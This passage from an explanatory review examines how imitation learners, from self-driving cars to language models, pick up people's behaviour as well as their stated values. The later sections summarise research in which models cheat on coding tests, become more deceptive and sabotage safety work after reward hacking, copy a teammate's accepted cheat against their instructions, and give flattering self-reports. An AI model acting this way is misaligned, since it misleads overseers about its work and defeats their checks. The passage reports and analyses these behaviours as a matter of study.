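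The clone followed the safe-speed rule in every case in clear weather, on wet roads and on bends, but in only 43.6% of cases on icy roads. Dagda and colleagues conclude that it had learned to match its expert, but that the demonstrations "themselves do not always comply with traffic rules". This is the same problem as in the commuter's log. It is plausible here because the expert is a program, which would not slow down for ice unless somebody had written that into it.

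Their other results suggest a different explanation for at least some of the violations. The clone's throttle setting differed from the demonstrator's by an average of 47% of the full range, which made it a poor copy. Training on the rules cut that error to 19%, so the model copied the demonstrator more closely while breaking fewer rules. If the demonstrations had been the main source of the violations, a closer copy should have broken more. When the researchers left the speed rule out of the training, speed violations were still only 0.2%, compared with 0.1% when they included it. Much of the clone's speeding may therefore have come from copying badly.

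Some of the roads labelled icy may not have been icy either. The researchers collected their data in clear and rainy weather, and a separate AI model classified the road surface from the images, so it could have mistaken wet roads for icy ones. The quickest way to settle the matter would be to run the same checks on the demonstrator, because its pass rate is the denominator needed to calculate carry-over.

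The second stage of training used reinforcement learning. For each scene the computer tried four slightly different actions, projected the car's motion a short way ahead and calculated a reward for each:

reward = average rule score + 0.05 × share of rules obeyed − ‖a − a*‖²

The rule score is 1 for each rule obeyed and −1 for each rule broken, and rules that don't apply in the scene are not counted. The last term is the squared distance between the action tried, a, and the demonstrator's action, a*, so the model loses reward for departing from the demonstrations. The overall pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. Following distance improved least, perhaps because it also depends on what the car in front does.

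The same three checks supplied both the reward and the final grades, so high grades are partly to be expected. The researchers also had to choose the numbers in the checks, because the Code's advice to adapt speed to the conditions includes no formula. They tested the model on about 3,600 saved images rather than letting it drive, so errors had little chance to compound.

### Tesla's request to exceed the limit

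Tesla sells a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. It was called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, until Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe in late 2026. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, describes a neural network whose behaviours "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Trained operators did some of this driving, covering about two million miles in Europe to produce training data, so Tesla selects at least some of its demonstrators.

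The system doesn't fit the United Nations regulation on driver assistance, and Tesla asked for five exemptions. The fifth would let the car raise its maximum speed to suit the surrounding traffic, "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, describes a narrower function, in which the car adapts to other traffic only when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. Under Tesla's wording, the car could also exceed a limit it had read correctly.

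To support the request, Tesla analysed 708 randomly selected moments from its test cars' driving in Europe. In each one, the car was above the speed limit it had detected, the function had raised the car's maximum speed, and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way nearby. After excluding slow traffic, Tesla compared the car's speed with the speeds of nearby vehicles in 680 cases. The car was at or below the median in 98% of them. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

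This is decent evidence that when the car exceeds the detected limit with other cars around, it rarely drives faster than they do. It can't show what the car does on an empty road, or how often it exceeds the limit, since every sample was chosen because the car was exceeding it. The comparison is also partly circular, because a driver stuck behind the Tesla has to match its speed.

Tesla concludes that the function corrects for wrongly determined limits without causing excessive speeding. That conclusion depends on the legal limit at each of the 708 places. If a car detected a limit of 30 and drove at 48 with the surrounding traffic, it would pass Tesla's test whether the true limit was 50 and the car was driving legally, or the true limit was 30 and the car was speeding along with everyone else.

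### The Belgian road test

A Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists ran its own test of Tesla's supervised self-driving system in July 2026. The three-day test covered about 400 km, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) gives the group's main findings. In the Brussels region, the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the stretches of 30 km/h road tested. Its average speed on those stretches was 44 km/h, and higher where traffic flowed freely. In 20 km/h residential zones, it exceeded the limit in 42% of cases.

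The car often recognised the 30 km/h sign correctly but then displayed a limit of 50. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. But it was generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way.

A campaign group's three-day test can't establish how often the system speeds across Europe, and the group had an interest in the outcome. But anyone with the same car and a camera can easily check the most useful finding, the mismatch between sign and display. That mismatch also weakens a common defence of the system. Claims Journal (2026) reported in June that a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry told reporters the driver "remains 100% responsible", and that an Estonian official gave a similar reason for approving the system. A driver who believes a wrong limit on the screen can hardly correct the car's speed.

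### Objections and the state of EU approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for the Netherlands in April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. RDW says that correct use of the system makes roads safer and that the driver must always remain in control. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, it adds that it checked Tesla's data and carried out its own extensive investigation. Several other countries then accepted the Dutch approval, but use across the European Union needs a vote by a committee of member states.

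In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group based in Brussels, urged governments to reject both the traffic-matching function, which Tesla calls Contextual Max Speed, and Speed Offset, which lets the driver choose a speed above the limit. ETSC also objects to the procedure. According to its *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, the committee meets behind closed doors, yet its approval would oblige the European Commission to propose changes to the UN regulation. A decision about Tesla's car could therefore change the rules for every manufacturer.

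There is a safety argument for matching the speed of traffic. A UN working-party report on GlobalAutoRegs describes research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which linked large differences in speed on the same road to more crashes. A car that keeps to 50 while everyone else drives at 60 adds to those differences. At the same meeting, ETSC argued for systems that hold the car to the limit it detects. Such a system would stop deliberate speeding, but it would hold the car to 50 on a Brussels street where the car takes that to be the limit.

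Some drivers say they want the freedom to speed. A columnist for Electrek writes that "nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone" when other traffic is doing 60, and complains that a software update replaced the driver's own choice of speed offset with preset modes. The modes range from "Sloth", which drives below the limit, to "Mad Max". Just Auto reports that Tesla doesn't offer them in Europe. For a driver like this one, a car that speeds is doing what its owner says they want, so the conflict is between the owner and the law.

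Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that Tesla will now let its cars in Europe exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%. RDW approved the change at Tesla's request. On a 50 km/h road, this lowers the maximum from 75 km/h to 55 km/h, which is also the favourite speed of the commuter in the running example.

The new margin may do little to solve the problem in Brussels. If the car applies the margin to the limit on its display, it could still reach 55 km/h on a 30 km/h street that it treats as a 50 km/h street. The average of 44 km/h that the Belgian group measured would still be allowed.

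By late November, 12 of the 27 EU member states had accepted Tesla's system, three short of the number needed, according to Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026). Italy was the latest. Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026) reports that Germany's transport minister supports quick approval across the EU. The Swedish Transport Administration, however, recommended voting against the system if its demands went unmet. The committee met twice without voting and then postponed its next meeting to 15 December, according to The News International's *EU delays key talks to approving Tesla’s self-driving tech* (2026). A vote is possible on that date, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). In early December, Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reported that the Commission wanted further safety changes before granting approval.

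### Why the car speeds

A Tesla that does 44 in a 30 zone may have learned to speed from human drivers. It could also have the wrong speed limit for the road, its driver could have set it to exceed the limit, or Tesla could have designed it to keep up with traffic. Each cause would produce speeding in different places and need a different fix.

| Explanation | Where the car should speed | What should stop it |
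|---|---|---|
| It copies the people in its training data | Wherever those people sped, even on an empty road with the correct limit on the display | Retraining on drivers who keep to the limit |
| It has the wrong limit | Only where its limit is higher than the legal one | Correcting the limit |
| The driver set an offset | Everywhere, by about the amount of the setting | Setting the offset to zero |
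| Tesla designed it to match traffic | Where the surrounding traffic is fast | Switching off the traffic-matching function |

The wrong limit is the best-supported explanation for the car's speeding on 30 km/h streets in Brussels. The display showed 50, and a car using that limit might average 44, as this one did, after slowing down for junctions and other traffic. The camera often read the sign correctly and the error arose later, so "misread signs" isn't quite accurate. Tesla's system combines camera images with map data, so an outdated map could be overriding the sign, though the test doesn't establish this.

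Some of the speeding elsewhere must be by design, because Tesla has asked regulators in writing for permission to let its cars exceed the detected limit. The cut from 50% to 10% also shows that Tesla can change how far its cars may exceed the limit without waiting for people to drive differently.

But a maximum speed doesn't determine how fast the car goes below it. In a network trained on human driving, whether the car goes 44 or 38 probably depends a good deal on the people it learned from. So the explanations can be true together. A wrong limit or a generous margin allows the car to speed, and learned habits may determine by how much.

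A car that matches the traffic also copies human speeding, but from the drivers around it at the time, not from those in the training data. Even if Tesla trained the network only on operators who never exceeded a limit, a car with this function could still do 60 in a 50 zone because everybody else was doing 60.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need a second-by-second log of the legal limit, the limit the system was using, the offset, whether the traffic-matching function was active, and the speed of other vehicles. Tesla presumably has most of this data already. An independent tester could partly separate the explanations by driving the same street repeatedly with the offset at zero, both in traffic and early on a Sunday morning. If the car still did 44 on the empty street while the display showed 30, the strongest remaining explanation would be that it had copied human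 drivers. Only the manufacturer can run the more decisive experiment, which is to train one version of the network on all the demonstrations and another only on those within the limit, then compare them on the same roads with the same settings.

Even then, carry-over would depend on how people drive in the same places. Suppose Brussels drivers say they respect 30 km/h zones. If they exceed the limit on 80% of the stretches that the Belgian group tested, the car's rate of 55% gives a carry-over of 0.69, and the car speeds less often than they do. If they exceed it on 40%, carry-over is 1.38 and the car speeds more often.

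## Evidence from language models

Written text records both people's opinions and their actions, whereas a log of car speeds records only actions. On a web forum, a commuter may defend the speed limit and, a few pages later, boast about a record time to the office. Language models learn from both posts, so they are well suited to studying whether an imitator adopts people's stated opinions or their behaviour.

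### Text as a demonstration

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. This is behavioural cloning, with the preceding text as the situation and the next token as the action. The policy with the lowest loss produces each token as often as the writers did in the same situation. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) similarly describes the models as mathematical models of the statistical distribution of tokens in human writing.

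Some of that writing states values, as survey answers and codes of conduct do. Some records conduct, as court reports and accident statistics do. Some is itself conduct. Writing a computer program that passes a test by trickery, for example, is an act of cheating.

Suppose a collection of text contains a questionnaire and a trip log from each of many drivers. In 90% of the questionnaires, the driver claims to keep to the speed limit, but 80% of the logged trips exceed it. A model that has learned this collection perfectly will fill in a questionnaire with "I keep to the limit" 90% of the time and continue a log with a speed over the limit 80% of the time. It reproduces both what the drivers say and what they do, and an engineer will see one or the other depending on whether the prompt looks more like a questionnaire or a log.

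In real text, people probably write about their principles and reasons more than they record their ordinary acts. Many of the records they do make are self-reports, which can be as inaccurate as the nurses' estimates of their own hand hygiene. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng, et al., 2025) adds that editing removes mistakes and faulty reasoning from blog posts, articles and books. A model trained on them may underestimate how often people make mistakes and reason badly.

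Developers then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on rewards such as people's ratings. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one account in which the model first learns a range of characters from text, and the later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. A gap between what the finished model says and what it does could come from either stage.

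### What models endorse and what they choose

Researchers who test language models for a gap between stated and revealed preferences say that models "endorse" values and "prefer" options. These words describe patterns in a model's output, whether or not the model has anything like a wish.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions that each set two principles against each other, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. They put each question in ten different wordings to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle. They then described specific situations, counted how often the model chose the option that fitted the principle, and calculated

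deviation = |share of choices that fit the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

The average deviation was 0.371 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle every time and followed it in 63% of situations would have a deviation of 0.37. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so the researchers left it out of the comparison.

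Some of these deviations are doubtful. GPT-4.1 approved of sacrificing one person to save five. In a driving scenario, it chose to swerve into one pedestrian to spare five, but not into two. Gu and colleagues count the last answer as a deviation, although the general question involved only one victim. Another general question was about whether people care more about looks than money in a partner. That concerns other people's values, but the model then had to pick a partner itself, as "Peter" or as "Kate". Nottingham, who worked on a later study of the same gap, objects to giving a model a human identity.

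In the one instructive result from the Peter and Kate question, GPT-4.1 chose the better-looking partner when answering as Peter and the richer one when answering as Kate, but it cited compatibility as the reason and never mentioned gender. Like the preschoolers who copied the watched adult, it gave no useful explanation of its choice.

In the later study, *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. They got each model's stated ranking by asking it to compare the values in pairs, and its revealed ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They then varied the available answers and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

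| Answers on offer | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|
| A forced choice in both parts | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| "Equal" or "depends" also allowed when comparing values | Higher for most models, about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| "Equal" or "depends" also allowed in both parts | Near zero or negative for many models |

A researcher could therefore report, from the same model, either that Llama's choices have little to do with its stated values or that they follow those values fairly closely. Hypothetical bias in humans also depends on how the question is worded, but few human studies show a change this large from adding two answer options.

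Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before ranking the values, which explains part of the variation in the figures. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that answers "depends" nine times in ten leaves only 12 pairs for the ranking. Neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of the stated comparisons, depending on the model. The figures near zero may therefore reflect a lack of data more than hypocrisy. The 0.7 is more informative, since it suggests that models mostly act on the values they choose when they could have stayed neutral.

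Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by adding a model's own stated ranking to its instructions before the dilemmas. This rarely helped, and it reduced agreement for every Claude model. They cite an earlier study in which a similar instruction improved results by about 23% with three values but only 4% with six, so a long list of values may be hard to apply.

### Choices with something at stake

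Most of these dilemmas are hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue that Gu and colleagues did not measure revealed preferences, because the model's answers had no consequences. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose tasks and then do them. The models tended to pick the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, they picked such a question over one without an unwelcome answer only about one time in seven.

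Having to do the task is a burden for a person, but it isn't clear that it is for a model. The study also doesn't compare the models' choices with their stated preferences. Its results are more useful as a warning that preferences may not come from training goals. Wang and colleagues doubt that these goals explain the models' aversion to tedious work, because developers often reward models for doing it. The aversion might come from text in which people complain about such work, though nobody has tested that.

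Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared language models' statements with their decisions. They gave four models descriptions of patients and asked each model how likely the disease was. In a separate prompt, the model had to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then assumed that the decisions followed a Boltzmann choice model, with expected costs in place of rewards.

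The unknowns are the penalties for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral. If the penalty for a miss is ten times the penalty for a false alarm and deferring isn't an option, the best policy is to diagnose whenever the probability of disease is above 1 in 11. Yamin and colleagues found the penalties that best explained each model's decisions, and also asked the model what penalties it would use.

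| Model | Decisions that fit the costs it reported | Decisions that fit the costs inferred from its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% |

The inferred costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. But the reported costs did badly even without that comparison. With three possible actions, picking at random would match a third of the decisions, and the costs reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched fewer. Compared with how they decided, all four models tended to overstate how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm, as a cautious-sounding doctor might.

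A model's stated choices can be consistent with one another and still predict its behavior poorly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to the stated choices of each of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94% of further stated choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict how the same models would play the last round of economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would take for itself.

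### The same tests for people and models

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave people and models the same two tests. One was a standard questionnaire that scores ten values, such as security, benevolence and power. The other presented real requests for advice from Reddit, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. The correlation between reported values and the values behind the choices was 0.41 for the 47 people who passed the attention checks and 0.32 for ten models.

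The similar figures for people and models are suggestive, but they may be due more to the tests than to those who took them. Anyone's answers to a questionnaire about themselves could differ from the advice they would choose for a stranger. Two language models also wrote the possible actions. If they made the options for "power" sound unpleasant, both people and models would avoid them, regardless of what they said about power in the questionnaire.

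The models were also far more alike than the people. In the advice test, the correlation between any two models' choices was at least 0.99, while between two people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' average choices had a correlation of 0.99 with the human average. This is as one would expect if the models imitate the combined records of many people, in which one person's contradictions between what they say and what they do disappear unless many others share them.

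### Whether the gap comes from people

A gap between a model's stated and revealed preferences need not come from the human writing it learned from. Developers may have trained the model carefully on how to talk about values and much less on how to make decisions. Reinforcement learning can also teach behavior that no writer demonstrated. Che and Wu (2026) found in *Greed Is Learned* that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue a score it is shown at the expense of its real task. Changing the answer format alone can also create a gap, so some models may have no settled values for their choices to contradict.

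If the gap between stated and revealed preferences comes from people, it should already exist in models trained on text alone, before any later training. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) tested five models before and after that later training. They inferred each model's values from its short decisions on everyday dilemmas, and again from the order in which it presented its arguments in long answers. The two sets of values agreed only weakly in the models trained on text alone, and later training improved agreement modestly, so it didn't create the mismatch. But the inferred values also shifted when a model gave ten arguments instead of five, which looks more like instability than a human habit of saying one thing and doing another.

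If models inherit the gap from people, it should also resemble the human gap in detail. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether models, like people, choose a premium product more often when the purchase is a treat than when it is routine. Every model did, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose premium after a cue about pleasure as after one about practical use. Paying with a gift card shifted choices in the same direction as it does in people, but much less than the other cues did, even though similar changes affect people substantially.

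Liu and colleagues found a case where models match what people believe about conduct better than conduct itself. They used a record of human choices between gambles, and asked models to predict the choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. The correlation between that rule and what people actually chose was only 0.48. When the prompt asked GPT-4o to choose for itself, as a participant would, the correlation with the rule was still 0.90. (Asked to predict monkeys, it gave less rational answers, which were closer to what the humans had done.)

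People make the same mistake about one another. In a second experiment, models had to infer a person's likes and dislikes from a choice that person had made. Psychologists had earlier given the same problems to people, who interpreted the choices as if the chooser were rational. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. The simplest reading is that the model learned more from text about how people explain choices than about how they make them.

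Step-by-step reasoning may explain some of this, since a model that writes out the sums tends to follow them. Without it, predictions were noisier and matched neither people nor the rule well. But the result is still a reason for caution about using a language model as the demonstrator model in IRL, because the model would treat the commuter's lapses as considered choices.

Models also give flattering answers about themselves on personality questionnaires. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, varied how many questions a model saw at once. According to Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, the bias appeared once a model had answered a handful of questions, which was enough to make clear that it was taking a personality test. All the models tested showed the bias, and newer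 ones showed it more strongly.

This resembles human social desirability bias, and models could have picked it up from text by people who wanted to look good. Training on people's approval could also produce it, as could training a model to play a pleasant assistant, though that model would be describing its role accurately. The comparison with people is limited, however. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* reports that models' answers to such tests deviate systematically from typical human answers, so a score doesn't mean the same thing for a model as for a person.

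### When the text calls the conduct a mistake

Text often both describes an act and condemns it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether a model follows the act or the condemnation. They used loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A loss aversion of 1 means that losses and gains count equally. They showed GPT-4o the summary of one of three reviews of research on people, then offered it a series of bets.

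| Review shown to GPT-4o | Loss aversion reported in people | Loss aversion in GPT-4o's bets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.09 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | 1.79 |

Brown and colleagues describe loss aversion as a disproportionate reaction, yet GPT-4o bet much as their participants had. Qwen, a Chinese model, shifted its bets in the same direction but much less. In another test, the researchers described an invented experiment with either 43 or 10,583 participants. The models copied the behavior of the small sample about as readily as that of the large one.

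This result is weaker because the prompt instructed the models to answer using only the summary, which gave them little to rely on except how people bet. When GPT-4o considered all the bets together, most of the copying disappeared. Still, the models followed the reported behavior rather than the judgment of it. The experiments involved only prompting, not training, but if training works the same way, newspaper articles that condemn speeding may also teach models to speed.

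### Training on records of choices

Centaur is a language model trained to predict human choices. Binz and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text but computed the loss only on the participants' choices. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the original Llama did and, in nearly all the experiments, better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for the task.

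A language model can learn how people choose if its developers train it to predict people's choices, so the overly rational predictions that Liu and colleagues found are not a fixed limit of these models. In ordinary training text, however, records of choices are a tiny share of the tokens, and explanations surround them.

Centaur imitates people playing laboratory games for points and small sums of money. It predicts their choices but wasn't built to judge whether they would stand by them. Computing carry-over would require asking the participants what they valued, which researchers have no reason to do in most experiments on gambles.

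### The same deeds with different words

Other researchers have kept the demonstrated behavior the same and changed the text around it. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. A second model was trained on equally insecure code, but the user had asked for it to be insecure, for example to teach a security class. This model gave almost no harmful or hostile answers to the unrelated questions.

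Inoculation prompting, which two research groups presented in October 2025, applies this finding. The engineer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, trains the model on them, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In a harmless illustration, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still in capitals. Wichers and colleagues applied the method to programs that pass a test by special-casing it. Training with an instruction to write such programs made the model write fewer of them when nobody asked.

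An ordinary behavioural clone would learn nothing from an instruction that never varies, but a language model already associates the instruction with a kind of behaviour before this training starts. Because the instruction already makes that behaviour likely, the examples put less pressure on the model to change how it behaves when the instruction is absent.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat and also became more willing to deceive and to sabotage safety work. Adding one line to the training prompt that made cheating acceptable reduced this wider misconduct by 75% to 90%, though the model cheated as much as before.

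*Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes the researchers' explanation that the model had learned from text that cheating and worse misconduct go together, so learning to cheat made the rest more likely. On this account, permission to cheat breaks that link. The blogger replies that a problem has no real fix if the fix is a well-chosen prompt. That seems too harsh given the size of the reduction, but the method is awkward because engineers have to know about the bad conduct in their data before they can write an instruction that asks for it. They can do this for a clone that speeds, since the speed limit is posted, but not for a clone with a fault nobody has noticed.

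The explanation also suggests that what people write about an action affects what a model learns from it. Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Before later training, they trained models on documents they had written that discussed cheating by AI models without showing any examples. Models trained on documents that said AI tended to cheat became more deceptive and flattering, and sometimes tampered with tests. Later training as an assistant removed the worst of this behavior, but not all of it.

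Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added documents about AI to models' pretraining data. The rate of misaligned answers on their tests fell from 45% to 9% when the added documents described well-behaved AI. Later training the models as assistants weakened this effect but did not erase it.

Statements in text can therefore shape behavior that no demonstration showed. But these documents mostly describe how AI behaves rather than explain why a value matters. The studies also don't test what happens when demonstrations contradict the documents. In the driver example, such a test would train one model on a good case for speed limits and another on unrelated text, then train both on the same speeding log.

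### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Language models increasingly work in teams, where they read one another's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when a teammate's conduct conflicts with a stated rule. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a single working session of a model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to get around a test and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

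Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without an example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when their instructions included one added sentence stating that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Nearly all copied it when it was labelled accepted. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Most agents also copied the cheat when it was labelled rejected. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw them, 59 cheated anyway.

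In one experiment, agents cheated far more often than the teammates whose work they saw. The agents saw unlabelled work by six teammates, one of whom had cheated. A clone that sampled from its teammates' conduct would cheat about 17% of the time, but 61 of the 80 agents (76%) cheated, evidently because they were picking out the code that passed the test. If the rule in the instructions is treated as the teammates' stated value, carry-over is about 4.6.

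Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may take the acceptance of a cheat as permission, which fits the effect of the labels and the reasons they often wrote down. Or they may learn a method from the record, which fits the fact that they copied even rejected cheats, since they had no honest way to pass. Both probably contribute. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference, so agents were influenced more by what the cheater did than by the recommendation.

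A chat message from an honest teammate that named the faulty test and repeated the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. The warning worked much less well after the system had accepted the cheat. In that case 82% of warned agents cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat carried no label. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating reached 30% after three rounds if the honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings.

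The models' weights stayed fixed, so the copying came from what agents had just read, not from training. The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A fresh agent working from the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time, barely more than the 32% in its own comparison group. If developers later trained a model on the team's accepted work, the cheats would become demonstrations labelled as accepted, and Vaid leaves open whether the model would learn them permanently.

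The same record also affected models differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the variation, but cites another team's finding that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

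## Using statements alongside demonstrations, and which to trust

The commuter's log fits a driver who likes 55 km/h as well as it fits one who wants to keep to 50 but has a habit of speeding. An engineer can ask the driver which is true. The driver may answer falsely, but the learner can still treat the answer as evidence, weighing it by how likely each kind of driver would be to give it.

Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first. An interviewer asks what speed is right for this road, and the driver says "50 is right". A driver who values 50 would say this with probability 0.9. A driver who values 55 might say it too, because it sounds responsible, with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that this driver values 50:

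(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

The log drops out of the calculation because both explanations predict it equally well.

The change is small because so many drivers who value 55 would also say that 50 is right. Fewer of them would say so on an anonymous questionnaire, where nobody can think worse of them. If the probability that they say it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the same answer raises the probability that the driver values 50 to 0.75. The table also includes the cases in which the driver doesn't say that 50 is right.

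| Driver's answer | Chance if the driver values 55 | Chance if the driver values 50 | Resulting probability that the driver values 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "50 is right", to an interviewer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| "50 is right", anonymously | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Anything else, to an interviewer | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Anything else, anonymously | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.13 |

An unflattering answer is stronger evidence than a flattering one, since people who value 50 have little reason to deny it.

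These probabilities are invented, and an engineer would struggle to measure the real ones. If the two kinds of driver were equally common, 75% of drivers would say "50 is right" to an interviewer and 60% would say it anonymously. A survey could detect that drop, but the drop would be the same if anonymity made both kinds of driver a little less likely to say it, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.75. The anonymous answer would then raise the probability only to 0.63. Learning from statements requires a model of how values turn into words, just as learning from demonstrations requires a model of how values turn into actions, and the answers alone don't show which model is right.

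### One formula for words and deeds

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave such models a common form. They treat whatever a person does or says as a Boltzmann choice from a set of options:

P(c | r) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) ÷ [sum of exp(β·r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′]

Here c is the option the person chose and r is the reward function the robot is trying to learn. A reward function can score a drive but not a sentence, so a "grounding" function, ψ, translates each option into robot behaviour. The number β measures how reliably the person picks good options. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very high they almost always choose the best option.

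With a demonstration, the options are all the drives the person could have given, and ψ maps each drive to itself. With a comparison, the options are the two drives on the screen. When a person switches a robot off, the options are stopping it and leaving it running, so the robot learns that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. With language, the options are everything the person might have said, and each statement stands for all the behaviour consistent with it.

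A robot can avoid reading an instruction too literally by considering what else the person could have said. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. Someone who wanted it to stay still would have said that instead. By the same reasoning, a car told to keep to the speed limit can infer that its owner still wants to get to work, even though staying parked would satisfy the instruction.

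The robot combines several kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. An engineer who thinks that people's statements reflect their preferences more accurately than their driving does can give statements a higher β than demonstrations.

The standard formula handles instructions better than survey answers, as the commuter's case shows. Suppose the commuter can say "keep to 50", "go 55" or "go 60", and β is 4. A driver who likes 55, with the rewards fitted earlier (0, 0.92 and 0.41), would say "keep to 50" only 2% of the time. A driver who wants to obey the limit, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, would say it 87% of the time. Hearing "keep to 50" would therefore raise the probability that the commuter wants to obey the limit from 0.50 to 0.98, compared with the 0.60 calculated for the interview. The formula assumes that people choose their words based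 on what the robot will do in response. That is reasonable when owners instruct their own cars, because an owner who likes 55 and asks for 50 gets a slower ride. An answer to an interviewer doesn't affect the ride, so the driver may choose it for how it sounds. An engineer who uses survey answers has to add that motive to the model. Jeon and colleagues warn that if a robot's model of the person is wrong, it may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

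Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward. If an interviewer asked the driver the same question ten times and the learner counted every "50 is right" separately, the probability would rise to 0.98. But whatever produced the first answer, sincerity or vanity, probably produced the other nine too.

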